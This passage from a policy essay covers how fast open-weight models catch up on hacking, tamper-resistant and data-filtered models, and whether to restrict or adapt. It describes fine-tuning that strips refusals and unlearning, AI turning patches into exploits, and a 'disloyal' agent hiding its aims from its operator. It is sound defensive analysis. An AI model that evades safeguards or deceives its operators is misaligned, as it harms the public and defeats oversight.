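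The lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, estimates it at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

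CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. It judged the model's overall capability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a general lag of six months rather than Epoch AI's four. The difference may come from the choice of tests and models, so planners should allow for either figure. For hacking, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since July.

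The time available could be shorter than these figures indicate, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and a determined attacker could probably do better with them. It could also be longer, because AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and because open models may take longer to match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that the leading closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that a joint test by AISI and CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

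Small actors may also have to wait longer than well-equipped ones. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year. Someone who uses only his own hardware might therefore be up to a year behind, but can shorten the wait by renting a larger machine.

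Self-defeat by malicious developers adds little to the several months defenders already have. If a gang loses a week to testing and repairing a misaligned model, defenders gain that week, but they gain no time if the gang downloads a version that already works.

Whether a few months is enough depends on what defenders have to do. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. The obvious response is to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. A large software company can make that change fairly quickly, but hospitals with old equipment are likely to need much longer.

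A developer can also create extra time by delaying a release. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners tested the model during the delay and that Z.ai then published it under a permissive licence. Two weeks is enough time to fix some flaws in widely used software, but not enough for most organisations to install all the fixes.

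### Open models designed to stop working

Developers could try to make their models resist malicious retraining. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed training an open model so that it is hard to fine-tune for a chosen harmful task. The developer repeatedly simulates an adversary fine-tuning the model for that task, then adjusts the model so that this fine-tuning works as poorly as possible. In a small experiment, the method largely stopped a language model from learning to infer people's gender from their biographies, while still letting it learn to identify their professions.

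Later methods are designed to make harmful retraining damage the whole model. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced SEAM, which arranges the model's parameters so that changes that make it better at harmful tasks also make it worse at ordinary ones. The model keeps refusing harmful requests after light retraining, but after heavier retraining it stops producing useful text at all. *CTRAP* (2025) describes a similar "collapse trap", which is meant to stay inactive when someone fine-tunes the model for a legitimate purpose.

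A model that collapses is much better for the public than one that becomes disloyal. In the earlier calculation of expected harm, a disloyal agent that remained capable could do ten times as much damage as a loyal one. A collapsed model does almost no damage because it can no longer write working code or carry out a plan. The failure would also be obvious to its operator, who might try another model but wouldn't be running an agent that had hidden its aims from him.

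Nobody should build open models designed to turn against malicious owners. Such a model would have to decide who is malicious, and it would sometimes misjudge a security researcher or a doctor. It would also have to be both capable and willing to deceive people, which is a dangerous combination in any agent.

Making the collapse reliable is difficult. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this expensive. Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning can often undo current methods for making models refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge. In one case, leading methods for making a model forget had only hidden the knowledge, and training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back.

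Published results may also overstate how well these methods work, because a defence can withstand the attacks its inventors tried and fail against slightly different ones. *TamperBench*, a set of standard tests, was designed partly because researchers had used such varied data and attacks that their claims were hard to compare. Before relying on a defence, an official should therefore want to see it survive outsiders' attempts to break it.

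Even a reliable trap would protect the public only if criminals couldn't get a similar model without one. A gang whose model collapses can download another developer's. Developers would have to put traps in all the leading open models, or at least in the ones that would seriously help a criminal.

### Open models that never learned the dangerous material

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text with material relevant to biological weapons filtered out. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

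This is a strong result, because the attacker has to teach the model the missing subject instead of just removing a refusal. An attacker with enough data and skill can still do this, but a small actor who has to assemble hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text faces a much larger job than one who needs a few thousand examples. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

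Filtering has known limits. A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if a person supplies it in the conversation or the model finds it with a search tool. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can keep a model from learning much of a scientific field, but does less to change general tendencies such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

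How the data is filtered matters too. OpenAI removed some dangerous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than expected, so the partial reduction apparently had little effect. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning may restore filtered abilities in models trained on biological sequences, though these are a different kind of system from chatbots.

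Filtering has a further advantage over hoping that malicious developers lose control of their models, because it does not itself give a capable model a reason to act against anyone, whether it works or fails. If it works, the operator gets a model that is ignorant of a dangerous subject and otherwise behaves normally. If it fails, the operator gets a model that knows more than its developer intended, which is roughly what he would have had without filtering.

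### Restricting access, adapting to it, and releasing with defences

People who want to restrict access would keep the most dangerous models closed, or give them only to vetted users. *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, for example, recommended limiting the open release of the most powerful models. The case for restriction is strongest where a single success could kill many people, since even a high failure rate among malicious developers would leave a large chance that one of them succeeds.

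Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, makes the best-known objection in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls quickly, so ever more people can reach it. To keep it from all of them, governments would have to control ever more computers and monitor ever more people. A restriction in one country also does little if a developer elsewhere publishes a similar model four months later.

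Toner would instead use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to make society less vulnerable to it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had set out a broader version of this idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They distinguish measures that prevent harmful use, defend against it when it happens, and remedy the damage. For an AI-assisted fraud, these could be laws and policing, bank checks that stop a suspicious payment, and compensation for the victim. Most such measures don't depend on whether the fraudster's model obeys him.

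The main weakness of adaptation is that some defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. No country can develop and stockpile treatments for every plausible engineered disease in four to seven months, though a software company may be able to fix a flaw in a few days. There may also be harms that nobody can defend against well, however much they spend. Poorer countries and small organisations would be the last to adapt, and criminals could focus on them.

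This objection doesn't show that restricting access would work better over the long run. But restrictions could lengthen the buffer, so the two approaches are less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggest. Delaying a model's release by two months would extend a four-month buffer to six months, provided nobody else published an equally capable model in the meantime.

Tse and colleagues favour open release with defences. They point out that open models let outsiders look for flaws, help researchers who can't afford their own, and allow a hospital or a bank to run security tools without sending its data to another company. Under their framework, a developer would publish a model freely if the risk were broadly acceptable even after malicious retraining. If the risk were higher, the developer would release the model in stages or only to approved users, and above a set limit it would postpone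 release.

The difficulty with this position is that it relies on a judgment made before release that nobody can reverse afterwards. Current safeguards often don't survive retraining, and tests may miss what an attacker will achieve with future tools. A series of releases can also add up to a large risk even if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend, but a company whose competitors have already published something nearly as capable will have little commercial reason to stop releasing models.

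The weight each approach deserves depends on the harm. For fraud and most hacking, where damage comes from many separate attacks and defenders can improve quickly, adaptation and fairly open release look reasonable. For help with biological weapons, it makes more sense to filter the training data and hold back a model that still fails a serious malicious fine-tuning test. A government can adopt either policy without deciding whether malicious developers will lose control of their models. If many of them do, fewer attacks will succeed than the government planned for, but it will still need to be ready for agents that nobody controls.
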